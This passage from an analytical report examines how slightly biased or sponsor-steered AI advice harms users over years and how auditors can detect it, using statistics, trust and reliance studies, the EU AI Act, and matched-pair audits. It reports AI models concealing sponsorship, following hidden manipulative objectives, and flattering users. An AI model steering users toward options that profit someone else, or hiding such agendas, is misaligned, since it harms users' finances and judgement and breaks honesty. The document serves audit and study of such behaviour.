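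Participants' trust then appeared to follow the AI's track record. Their average trust rating for the next answer was 4.1 after one "detected attack" and about 2 after ten in a row. It was 4.2 after one answer they had not flagged as an attack and more than 5.8 after ten in a row. The paper concludes that repeated detection erodes trust and a series of good answers restores it.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Fan and colleagues counted an attack as detected if the participant rated it between 1 and 3, so a sceptical person who rates everything low produces long runs of "detected attacks" followed by another low rating. The runs of good answers have the same problem. Only ten of the 40 answers were correct, and the order was random, so the chance that all ten would come in a row was less than one in ten million. The long runs of good answers are therefore probably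 runs of high ratings by trusting people. Some of the pattern may still be due to learning, but these averages can't separate learning from differences between people.

Two other results from the study don't have this problem. Participants trusted an answer equally whether the previous one had been right or wrong. In an analysis that allowed for differences between participants, trust fell by only 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole series, even though three quarters of the answers were wrong. As in the experiments without feedback, participants were not told which answers were wrong.

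In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 cases each, with help from a simulated AI that was right about two thirds of the time. After every decision, they saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Low trust was most common with an AI that made more errors and overstated its confidence, so people did respond when they could see that the advice was worse.

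The trust they had built up or lost was then linked to how they treated the next case. When their own first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, while those with lower trust accepted 8%. But the doctors with lower trust also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% for the others. This is a correlation among only 20 doctors, and the more trusting ones may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that a user who discovers that her assistant is sometimes wrong may start ignoring its good advice as well. If the bias was slight, she could easily lose more by doing so than she gains from avoiding the bad advice.

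### How long one user would need

Suppose the fictional woman writes down every piece of advice she follows and whether it worked out, and she never forgets or fools herself. Good advice works out 60% of the time, because even the best advice is subject to luck. Her assistant's biased advice works out 55% of the time. She knows that 60% is normal and wants to find out whether her assistant falls short.

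In an average year with one clear outcome a week, good advice would give her 31 good results and biased advice about 29. Luck alone typically moves the yearly total by three or four in either direction, so one year tells her almost nothing. To find out how many outcomes she needs, she can use a standard formula from statistics:

*n* = [ (*z*₁ √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ]²

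Here *p*₀ is the success rate of good advice and *p*₁ that of biased advice. The number *z*₁ is 1.645 if she accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest assistant, and *z*₂ is 0.84 if she wants an 80% chance of catching a biased one. With *p*₀ = 0.60 and *p*₁ = 0.55, the top of the fraction is 0.806 + 0.419 = 1.225. Dividing by 0.05 gives 24.5, and squaring that gives the number of outcomes she needs, about 600. At one outcome a week, she would need about eleven and a half years.

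She could save time by checking her tally after every outcome and stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The most efficient test of this kind would need about 370 outcomes on average to detect the assistant's bias, which would still take her seven years.

Because the gap between the two rates is squared, large biases are easy to detect, but halving the bias roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. An adviser that is normally right 60% of the time has only a 2.6% chance of being wrong four times in a row, so the participants who got feedback from Jones and colleagues had good reason to be suspicious after four conversations. Smaller differences quickly become impractical to detect. One of the AIs that Srinivasan and Thomason tested was right 71% of the time and another 64%. To tell these apart by the same standard, a person would need about 270 decisions, nine times as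 many as each participant made.

Real advice is harder to score than these assumptions imply. She credits bad advice if her knee heals by itself, and blames good advice if a good fund falls in a bad year. If she misjudges a share *m* of both good and bad outcomes, the gap she observes shrinks from *p*₀ − *p*₁ to (1 − 2*m*)(*p*₀ − *p*₁). If she misjudges one outcome in five, she sees rates of 56% and 53% and needs 1,700 outcomes. She never learns the answer to many questions, such as whether an apology would have ended the quarrel with her sister sooner.

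| Situation | Questions needed | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice works 60% of the time, biased advice 55%, every outcome is clear | 600 | 11.5 years |
| She misjudges one outcome in ten | 950 | 18 years |
| She misjudges one outcome in five | 1,700 | 33 years |
| Only one answer in three ever has a clear outcome | 1,800 | 35 years |
| The bias is half as large (57.5%) | 2,400 | 46 years |
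| The bias affects one question in five, and she counts them all | 15,000 | 286 years |

The first row also applies only if she already knows what success rate to expect. If she has to learn it from a second, unbiased adviser, she needs about 1,200 outcomes from each adviser.

Delayed outcomes make all of these times longer. If hers take five years to become clear, as they might for savings or a career change, she has to wait five more years for the last of them. By then the company will have replaced the model many times, and she can learn little about the current version from a tally that mixes ten.

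These calculations cover only what she can learn from results. When she can check the advice itself, for instance by looking up the two funds' fees, she doesn't have to wait, and someone who pools the records of thousands of users could collect 600 outcomes in a day. But she can't judge the assistant the way people ordinarily judge a restaurant or a plumber, by trying it for a while and seeing how it goes.

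### Whether reputation keeps advisers honest

An economist might object that the user doesn't need to run a test, because companies that sell assistants will lose customers if they give bad advice. A company that steers customers to earn one commission loses years of revenue if they find out. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler gave this argument its standard form in 1981, for firms that could secretly lower the quality of their products. In their model, honest firms earn a little more than their costs on each sale, and the prospect of losing those profits keeps them honest.

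A simple version shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a company earns a profit *π* per month from an honest assistant's user, and steering her would bring in an extra *g*. She notices the steering in any given month with probability *d*, and then she leaves for good. The company values next month's profit at a fraction *δ* of this month's. Honesty is worth *π*/(1 − *δ*) in total, and steering is worth (*π* + *g*)/(1 − *δ*(1 − *d*)). The company does better by staying honest if

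*g* ≤ *π* × *d* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Suppose the profit is $5 a month and *δ* is 0.99. If users notice steering at once, *d* is 1, and steering is profitable only if it brings in more than $495 a month per user. If a user takes eleven and a half years to notice on average, *d* is about 1/138, and the threshold falls to about $3.60 a month. The half percentage point in extra fees on savings of $20,000 comes to about $8 a month, so a fund company could make steering worthwhile by passing half of that to the assistant's company. If nobody ever notices, *d* is zero and any gain is enough.

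The formula makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it assumes that users never leave an honest assistant by mistake. Users who can't tell bad advice from bad luck sometimes will. If users leave honest assistants as often as steered ones, a company earns nothing extra by being honest, however many leave. Reputation rewards quality only to the extent that customers can judge quality from outcomes, so it works well for restaurants and badly for advice about savings.

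The best point in favour of the argument is that companies have more to lose than a single customer. A journalist who obtained a system prompt with a secret sponsor in it could damage an assistant's reputation with millions of users at once. What matters then is the chance that anybody exposes the company, which may be much higher than the chance that one user notices. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which shows that public complaints can work quickly. But that flattery was conspicuous, and fear of exposure can only restrain a bias that the company knows about. A company may not know that its assistant has learned from flawed training data to favour one fund.

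Competition has the same weakness, because a rival with better advice gains customers only if they can tell that the advice is better. Otherwise people choose by what they can observe, such as price, speed and how pleasant the assistant is. Since users tend to like agreement, competition may even favour a moderately flattering assistant. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested reputation and competition in a laboratory market for credence goods with 936 participants. Letting sellers build a reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices, but it did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable for treatment that failed to solve the customer's problem.

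Concern for reputation can make advice worse. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed this in 2003 with a model of an honest mechanic whose customers know that dishonest mechanics replace too many engines. To avoid looking dishonest, he recommends a cheap adjustment even when the car needs a new engine. Similarly, if users grew suspicious of any answer that named a sponsor's product, a developer might train its assistant to avoid such products even when one was the best choice.

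## Measuring the harm that builds up over time

Users seldom notice a small bias, and a company's concern for its reputation may not prevent one, so anyone judging an assistant needs to estimate how much harm a bias would do. Because nobody seems to have followed users of a steered assistant for years, the estimate has to combine experimental results with arithmetic. We can check some of its assumptions against studies lasting days to months, though none of those below tested an assistant that favoured one option for somebody else's benefit.

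### Calculating the loss

For one kind of decision, the expected loss per user is

expected loss = *n* × *s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*

Here *n* is the number of such decisions she brings to the assistant, and *s* is the share of them on which it steers her. A share *p*₁ of people choose the worse option after steered advice, compared with *p*₀ under some baseline. *L* is the loss from the worse choice. The total is the sum of the results for savings, appliances, health and so on.

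The measured harm depends heavily on the baseline. Researchers can compare the assistant's advice with the best available advice, which gives the welfare loss, or with no advice. The most realistic baseline is the advice the user would otherwise have received, perhaps from a bank employee or a relative, but researchers rarely know whom the user would have asked.

The choice of comparison can even turn a loss into a gain. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a simulation of people following AI advice about money. Most of the simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. Around 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000. Simulated users probably stick to a plan better than real ones, and according to Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, the advice often fails to adjust properly when someone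 loses a job. Still, an assistant that persuades someone who wasn't saving to start saving in an overpriced fund may leave her better off than no advice would, but worse off than honest advice would.

Now suppose the fictional woman saves $500 a month for 30 years in a fund that earns 6% a year after fees. With monthly compounding, she ends up with

500 × (1.005³⁶⁰ − 1) / 0.005 ≈ $502,000

The dearer fund charges half a percentage point more, so she earns 5.5%, and the same calculation gives about $457,000. Choosing it costs her about $45,000, or 9% of her savings. (With inflation at 2.5%, that is worth about $22,000 in today's money.)

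In the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, steering raised the share of people choosing the worse fund by 29.3 percentage points compared with no advice. If the assistant steers someone on this one decision, *n* and *s* are both 1, and the expected loss is 0.293 × $45,450, or about $13,300 per advised person. This is an average. About 29 people in 100 lose the full $45,450 because of the steering, and the others lose nothing from it.

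The same experiment has two other baselines. Each row below uses the same steered chatbot, and 34.4% of its users choose the better fund.

| Compared with | Share choosing the better fund | Extra bad choices from steering | Expected loss per advised person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chatbot promoting the better fund | 87.2% | 52.8 points | $24,000 |
| No advice | 63.7% | 29.3 points | $13,300 |
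| A human paid to promote the worse fund | 48.8% | 14.4 points | $6,500 |

A company could truthfully publish the smallest of these figures and a critic the largest, so an estimate of harm means little without a stated baseline.

All the dollar amounts are illustrative. The fee gap is an assumption, and a gap of one percentage point would raise the cost of the wrong choice to about $86,000. The 29.3-point effect comes from an online experiment where that choice cost a few pence. People might take more care with a pension, or do worse because real funds are harder to compare. Given chance variation in the experiment alone, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 36 points, which corresponds to an expected loss of $10,000 to $16,500.

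Losses that compound need separate treatment, because adding up the extra fees understates the loss. Over 30 years she pays about $25,000 in extra fees and misses out on another $20,000 in growth that money would have earned.

Compounding also puts most of the loss near the end. She is only $14 behind after one year, about $2,200 behind after ten, and $13,200 behind after twenty, which is less than a third of the final loss. If she notices after ten years and switches, she finishes about $7,200 short instead of $45,000. Finding the bias in the first decade, while the loss is still small, therefore prevents most of the harm.

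Losses on ordinary purchases add up without compounding, and they stay small. Suppose she asks about 40 appliances over the same period, the worse choice costs $30 more each time, and steering has the same effect on her choices. Her expected loss is about $350. Someone with limited time to test an assistant should probably start with decisions that people make once and live with for decades.

Multiplying by the number of decisions assumes that one decision does not affect the next. Li and colleagues argue that accumulated harm is more than a count of small failures. Repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, and details that a user shares for separate tasks can reveal more about her when combined. A later answer can also correct an earlier mistake. The true total could therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives, depending partly on whether people ask more often and follow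 the advice more readily over time.

### Human advisers paid by commission

Field research confirms that human advisers paid by commission sell dominated options, which are worse than an available alternative in some way and better in none. Greubel and colleagues cite two examples in their review. In a 2017 study by Anagol and co-authors, insurance agents working for commissions recommended unsuitable, strictly dominated products. In a 2019 study by Egan, brokers sold the more expensive versions of otherwise identical securities when they gained from doing so.

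Researchers and the industry disagree about how much this costs savers. In 2015, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that conflicted advice lowered returns on retirement savings by about one percentage point a year, twice the gap in the example above. It put the total loss at $17 billion a year. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, rejected the estimate, arguing that people who used brokers had bought better-performing funds than the estimate assumed.

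The measured harm also depends on what people would have done without the advice. In *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (2020), Chalmers and Reuter studied a retirement plan for university employees in Oregon that offered new members access to brokers for some years and then stopped. Once brokers were unavailable, the kind of people who would have used one turned more often to target-date funds, which hold a mix of investments that becomes safer as retirement approaches. The brokers' clients had earned less, adjusted for risk, than they would have in such funds, partly because broker fees averaged about 0.9% a year. In a plan without a sensible, low-fee default, the same brokers might have been better than no advice.

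It is also unclear how much of the cost comes from commissions. Linnainmaa and co-authors found in 2021 that Canadian advisers typically held the same kind of expensive funds as their clients, and kept doing so after leaving the profession. Many of these advisers apparently believed in what they sold. If so, banning commissions would remove only part of the loss. Similarly, removing a sponsor from an AI model's system prompt would not correct a bias the model learned from its training data.

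These field results make the savings example more plausible, because real advisers sell products like the more expensive fund and the disputed estimates are of a similar size or larger. They don't show what an AI adviser would cost, because a broker's fee partly pays for the broker's time, and a company that steers users through a chatbot would have different costs and customers.

### What studies of longer use measured

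The savings example assumes that people act on what an assistant tells them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the trial, 2,302 UK residents talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions.

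The difference between the groups comes from a randomised comparison, but it is based on what participants said they did. Some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. More than 60% reported following the advice even when an automatic rater judged that the stakes were high, so people don't seem to follow an assistant's advice only on trivial matters. This second finding is only a correlation, because participants shaped their own conversations.

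The researchers detected no lasting effect of the advice on well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may therefore have been doing better anyway.

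This result is only weak evidence that subtly poor advice is harmless. GPT-4o was not instructed to steer anyone, and a filter removed clearly harmful answers (without it, about 1% of participants would have seen one). At the follow-up, the group that received personal advice scored 0.02 lower on a combined measure of well-being, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. A loss of 0.01 per conversation is well within that range. If such losses added up, someone who asked for advice every week would score 0.5 lower after a year, far more than any difference in the trial. Reliably detecting a loss of 0.01 would take a trial about sixty times as large, with roughly 140,000 people.

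People may also take advice more readily as they get used to an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants' ratings of how readily they took the advice rose slightly with each session, by 0.08 points for those with an ordinary chatbot. They also came to see the chatbot as more competent.

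Everyone in this study used a chatbot, so the rise was not measured against a randomised control group. The daily change of topic could have affected the ratings, and the analysis left out people who dropped out, who may have liked the advice less. The researchers did randomise whether the chatbot personalised its answers. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less ready to take its advice by 0.34 to 0.39 points, more than the ordinary group gained over the five days. Jones and colleagues found only weak evidence that trust grows with use, and this study gives little reason to expect a large increase within a week.

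A longer experiment provides better evidence about reliance. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and intimate, and assigned participants to versions at random. They defined reliance as wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. The warmer versions raised reliance by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the wish for future AI companionship by 5.8 points. Participants did not find the warmer versions more helpful, and the warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

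The topic, which the researchers also assigned at random, mattered more. People who discussed personal and emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the AI than people who discussed British politics. This gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last, although the personal group rated its conversations as less helpful. That group also ended the month in marginally worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

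In this experiment, reliance grew with no sign that the advice was improving. If this also happens with ordinary assistants, people may bring them more decisions over time and follow their advice more often, which would make the loss larger than the formula predicts from a single session. This is an inference, because the experiment included no slanted advice. Kirk and colleagues also found that people wanted AI companionship more after a month of conversations than 1,506 others did after a single conversation, but they had not assigned people to the two groups at random.

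In a four-week study, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. These assignments had fairly small and mixed effects. The result that attracted most attention was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may well talk to a chatbot more.

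The longest of these studies has the same problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being at the end, but there was a small indirect one. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the end spent less time with others and had slightly lower well-being. Through this route, use one standard deviation higher at the start went with well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower at the end. These are all associations, and the second survey measured use, company and well-being at the same time, so it can't show whether people withdrew because of the chatbot or turned to it because they had little company.

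### Signs of harm in real conversations

The studies above asked volunteers to use a chatbot, so they don't show how often ordinary conversations put people at risk. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this potential for disempowerment.

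Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. At that rate, someone who had one conversation a day would have five to seven mild cases of each type in a year. But cases are concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with less than 1% of conversations on software.

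The mild cases are closest to subtly harmful advice, since they include flattering answers and failures to correct a small factual error. But they also include a user asking "should I send this now?", which hardly counts as harm. The number of mild cases is also uncertain. When the researchers compared the classifier's ratings with human ratings, over 95% were within one level of the human's. A conversation that the classifier rated mild and a person rated harmless would fall within that margin, so the comparison supports the rate of severe cases better than the rate of mild ones.

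The study mostly measured potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user did next. But in 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had done something that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then came back to say it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. These rates are probably too low, since most people who regret following advice won't return to the same conversation to say so.

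The method would also miss most steered advice. It could detect a flattering answer or a user who let the assistant judge for her, but it would probably have classed a calm, factually accurate recommendation of the more expensive fund as harmless. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not have noticed if an assistant favoured the same fund company in a hundred of them. Their figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often assistants give slightly poor advice.

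The study also examined a separate set of conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential received more favourable ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement. But users who had adopted false beliefs continued to rate their conversations favourably, which suggests that ratings reflect a harm only when the user discovers it.

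This matters for training on user approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like, on 360 invented prompts that were likely to produce risky answers. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but picking the answers it scored highest did not lower the share of risky ones. It did not substantially raise that share either, so the model did not favour risky answers as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest.

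In more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics does not fully explain the increase. The researchers do not know the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also produce this trend. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are risky and 40 are complaints about basic errors. If a new model cuts those complaints to 20, only 80 rated conversations remain, and the risky share rises from 5% to 6.25% although no more people are at risk.

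### Skill and independent judgement

Some losses are easier to understand in units other than money, which also avoids having to put a price on them. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the simplest hidden objective raised harmful shifts on personal problems by 29.5 points. If a bad choice prolongs a quarrel between sisters by three months, the formula gives an expected loss of about 27 days of estrangement per advised person. The three months are invented, and the choices in the experiment were imaginary.

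Loss of skill is harder to measure, partly because it doesn't always harm the person. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see her situation accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on her values. By that standard, the ability to compare two funds is worth keeping even for someone who always asks an assistant, because she needs it to notice when the assistant recommends the wrong one.

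A randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors (2025) suggests that relying on AI can weaken learning. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chat version did much better during practice, but on an exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The students were still learning the skill, so the experiment doesn't show that relying on AI makes people lose skills they already have.

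The evidence on established skills is more tentative. A 2025 study led by Krzysztof Budzyń compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The AI may not have caused the drop, since the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. The AI's advice wasn't deliberately biased in either study, so even good advice may reduce the skill people need to catch bad advice later.

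People may also stop asking each other for advice. In *Tailored to you*, participants who used an ordinary chatbot, or one that remembered earlier sessions, were less comfortable seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts after five days than before. The study had no comparison group that used no AI. However, one clear difference between the randomised groups was that people whose chatbot had information about them from a survey ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than those with the ordinary chatbot. An assistant's design may therefore influence whether users still seek a second opinion, which is one of the few ways they might discover a bias.

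Researchers often measure independence by asking people about it. The five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) asked participants whether AI had reduced their autonomy and whether they relied on it for important decisions. People can report a loss they have noticed, but they may not notice their judgement slowly weakening. Bastani and co-authors used a stronger test. They took the assistant away and compared people's performance with that of people who never had it. Nobody appears to have done this for everyday advice after years of use.

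Independence also affects which baseline to use over a long period. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who acts on distorted beliefs can end up in circumstances that reflect them. Suppose an assistant encourages the fictional woman to break with her sister, then gives her excellent advice on coping with loneliness for the next ten years. An evaluator who compares each answer with the best advice for her situation at the time will count one mistake followed by ten years of good advice. Comparing her life with the one she would probably have had under good advice from the start would also count the ten years of loneliness as harm, but the evaluator would have to estimate that other life without being able to observe it.

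## Auditing an assistant for consistent bias

An auditor can test the fictional woman's assistant for bias by asking it the same question twice with one detail changed. This doesn't require knowing how her life would have gone with better advice. If the detail makes no difference to her but the advice changes with it, something other than her interest may be influencing the answer. One changed answer proves little, because these models' answers vary even when the question stays the same, but a thousand pairs of answers can reveal a bias too small for any user to notice.

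### Choosing a standard

An auditor should decide what counts as a fault before seeing any results. The developer's own rules are a convenient starting point, because the developer can't easily object to them as unfair.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. One of its aims, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, is to avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two commitments that go further. The company promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out hidden agendas. It lets operators restrict what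 Claude does for users but not turn Claude against those users.

OpenAI's promise about system messages, like its promise about ads, does not bind other companies that build on its models. The word "intentionally" also excludes bias that the model picked up in training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour. It has released compliance tests that try to cover as many of the rules as possible with a few examples each. This is a sensible way to find rules that a model often breaks, but a few examples can't reveal that an assistant favours a sponsor in three answers out of a hundred.

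The law sets a different standard. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from a German regulator. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
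2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

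The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission's examples include a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learns them because they win approval from human raters. The ban does not cover a system if its manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

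It is unclear how far the ban covers harm that builds up slowly. The European Commission accepts that psychological harm may accumulate without being immediately apparent, and that the ban can apply before harm has happened. To judge whether harm is significant, it would consider cumulative effects, how many people are affected and how long the harm lasts. But it also requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", excludes minor influences on behaviour, and wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. On this reading, harm would probably not qualify if millions of people lost a few dollars each. One person's loss of $45,000 over thirty years might, if the assistant had used a deceptive technique to cause it. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

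European consumer law may be a better fit for slightly poor shopping advice. As the Commission explains, an authority applying the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision. The directive does not require significant harm.

Any hidden favouritism would conflict with the developers' stated aims, but the AI Act's ban depends on the size of the harm. An audit should therefore record both how often the assistant favours the operator and how much each case harms the user.

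### Matched pairs

The auditor first writes questions with a known best answer. The simplest way to do this is to include an option that is worse in one way and better in none, such as the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds. The auditor then writes two versions of each question that differ only in which option profits the operator. The system prompt mentions a commission on the more expensive fund in one version and on the cheaper fund in the other. The auditor asks each version in a separate conversation, so the two versions never appear together, and counts the pairs in which the assistant's recommendation changes.

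Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs. In 890 of them, the assistant recommends the same fund both times. In 70, it recommends whichever fund pays the commission, and in 40 it recommends whichever fund doesn't. The commission therefore has a net effect of 30 answers in 1,000, so the assistant recommends the more expensive fund 3 percentage points more often when that fund pays the commission than when the cheaper one does.

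If the commission had no effect, the 110 changed answers should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, measures how far the actual split is from even:

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (70 − 40) / √110 ≈ 2.9

Here *b* is the number of changes toward the profitable option and *c* the number away from it. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in a thousand. The true bias plausibly lies between 1 and 5 points.

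The 40 changes in the wrong direction are probably just the model's usual variation, which an auditor can check by repeating some questions word for word. Pairing also makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the assistant recommended the more expensive fund 200 times in one version and 170 times in the other. An auditor who compared only the totals, as if they came from unrelated sets of questions, would get a *z* of about 1.7 and probably conclude that the difference could be due to chance.

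Even with a bias of only three percentage points, 30 of every 1,000 people who asked would get the worse recommendation because of the commission. In the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, switching the provider that the chatbot promoted changed the choices of about 53 investors in 100. If people responded the same way here, about 16 of the 30 would buy the more expensive fund. That would cost each of them roughly $45,000 over thirty years, or an average of about $720 across all 1,000 people. These figures compare the assistant with one whose commission was on the better fund, so testing a third version with no commission would help to show what the sponsor costs users.

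The number of pairs determines how small a bias the audit can find. With about as many random changes as in this example, an auditor needs roughly 960 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 3 points, and 8,600 pairs for a bias of 1 point. If 1,000 pairs had shown 55 changes in each direction, a bias of up to about 2 points would still be possible. Auditors should report the largest bias they could have missed, because a small audit may find no bias even when one exists.

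These calculations assume that the questions are largely independent. A thousand questions made from twenty templates by changing names and prices provide less information than a thousand written separately. An auditor who tests twenty topics at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm, so any surprising result needs a second test with new questions.

Matched pairs of this kind detect only a bias that responds to the commission. If the assistant learned from flawed training data to favour one fund company, it will recommend that company in both versions and the net change will be zero. To find this bias, the auditor can swap the companies' names without changing the fees and returns listed for each option. To test for sycophancy, the auditor can change which fund the user says she prefers. Some of these changes could legitimately affect the advice, since one company may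 have better customer service, so the auditor has to describe each option fully enough to rule out such reasons.

Auditors usually use another model to read the thousands of answers and record what they recommend. In the replication of the flight-booking tests, Maier and colleagues at first let the grading model see the assistant's private reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning contained the words "Sponsoring Partners", copied from the system prompt, and the grading model counted this as disclosure to the user. As a result, the measured rate of concealed sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. In another error, the software looked for some models' answers in the wrong place and saved blanks. A person who had read twenty of the graded conversations would probably have caught both errors.

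### Comparing outcomes across many users

Matched pairs show what the assistant recommends, but not whether users follow the advice or end up worse off. To study this, a provider can randomly assign some users to the ordinary assistant and others to a version without the suspected cause of bias, such as the instruction about the sponsor, and later compare how the two groups' decisions turned out.

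The fictional woman needed eleven and a half years to tell advice that works out 55% of the time from the normal 60%. A provider with a comparison group can measure both rates, so it doesn't have to know the normal one in advance. The number of people it needs in each group is

*n* = [*z*₁ √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₀ is 0.60, *p*₁ is 0.55 and *p̄* is their average, 0.575. With *z*₁ and *z*₂ as in her case, the part in square brackets is 1.150 + 0.588 = 1.738. Squaring this and dividing by 0.05² gives about 1,210 people per group, each with one outcome. A large provider could recruit them in a day, though it would still have to wait for the outcomes.

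To detect a one-point difference, the provider would need about 30,000 people per group, which is still feasible. But rare steering is much harder to detect in outcomes than in matched pairs. Suppose the sponsor's influence changes only 3 answers in 100, and each changed answer lowers the user's chance of success by five points. The overall success rate then differs by 0.15 points, and the provider needs about 1.3 million people per group to detect the difference.

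A provider can reduce this number by generating both answers to every question and studying only the questions where the answers differ. It shows each user who asked one of these questions one of the two answers, chosen at random, and follows up. If the answers differ on 3% of questions, about 81,000 questions will yield the 2,420 people it needs.

The comparison version has to be free of the bias. If both versions come from a model that learned to favour one fund company, their users will do equally badly and the provider will see no difference. The provider also needs to learn users' outcomes, and thumbs-up ratings are no substitute. It can see whether someone clicked a link or came back the next day, but it would have to ask whether a user's knee healed. If only a third of users answer, it has to contact three times as many people as it needs answers from, and those who answer may differ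 from the rest.

### Simulated users and model judges

An assistant may influence a user gradually over a conversation, which a test with single questions would miss. Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often have a second model play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way in 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among emotional support, consumer advice, life planning, civic questions and decisions with unclear rules. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played the user. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics, such as false urgency and encouraging dependence.

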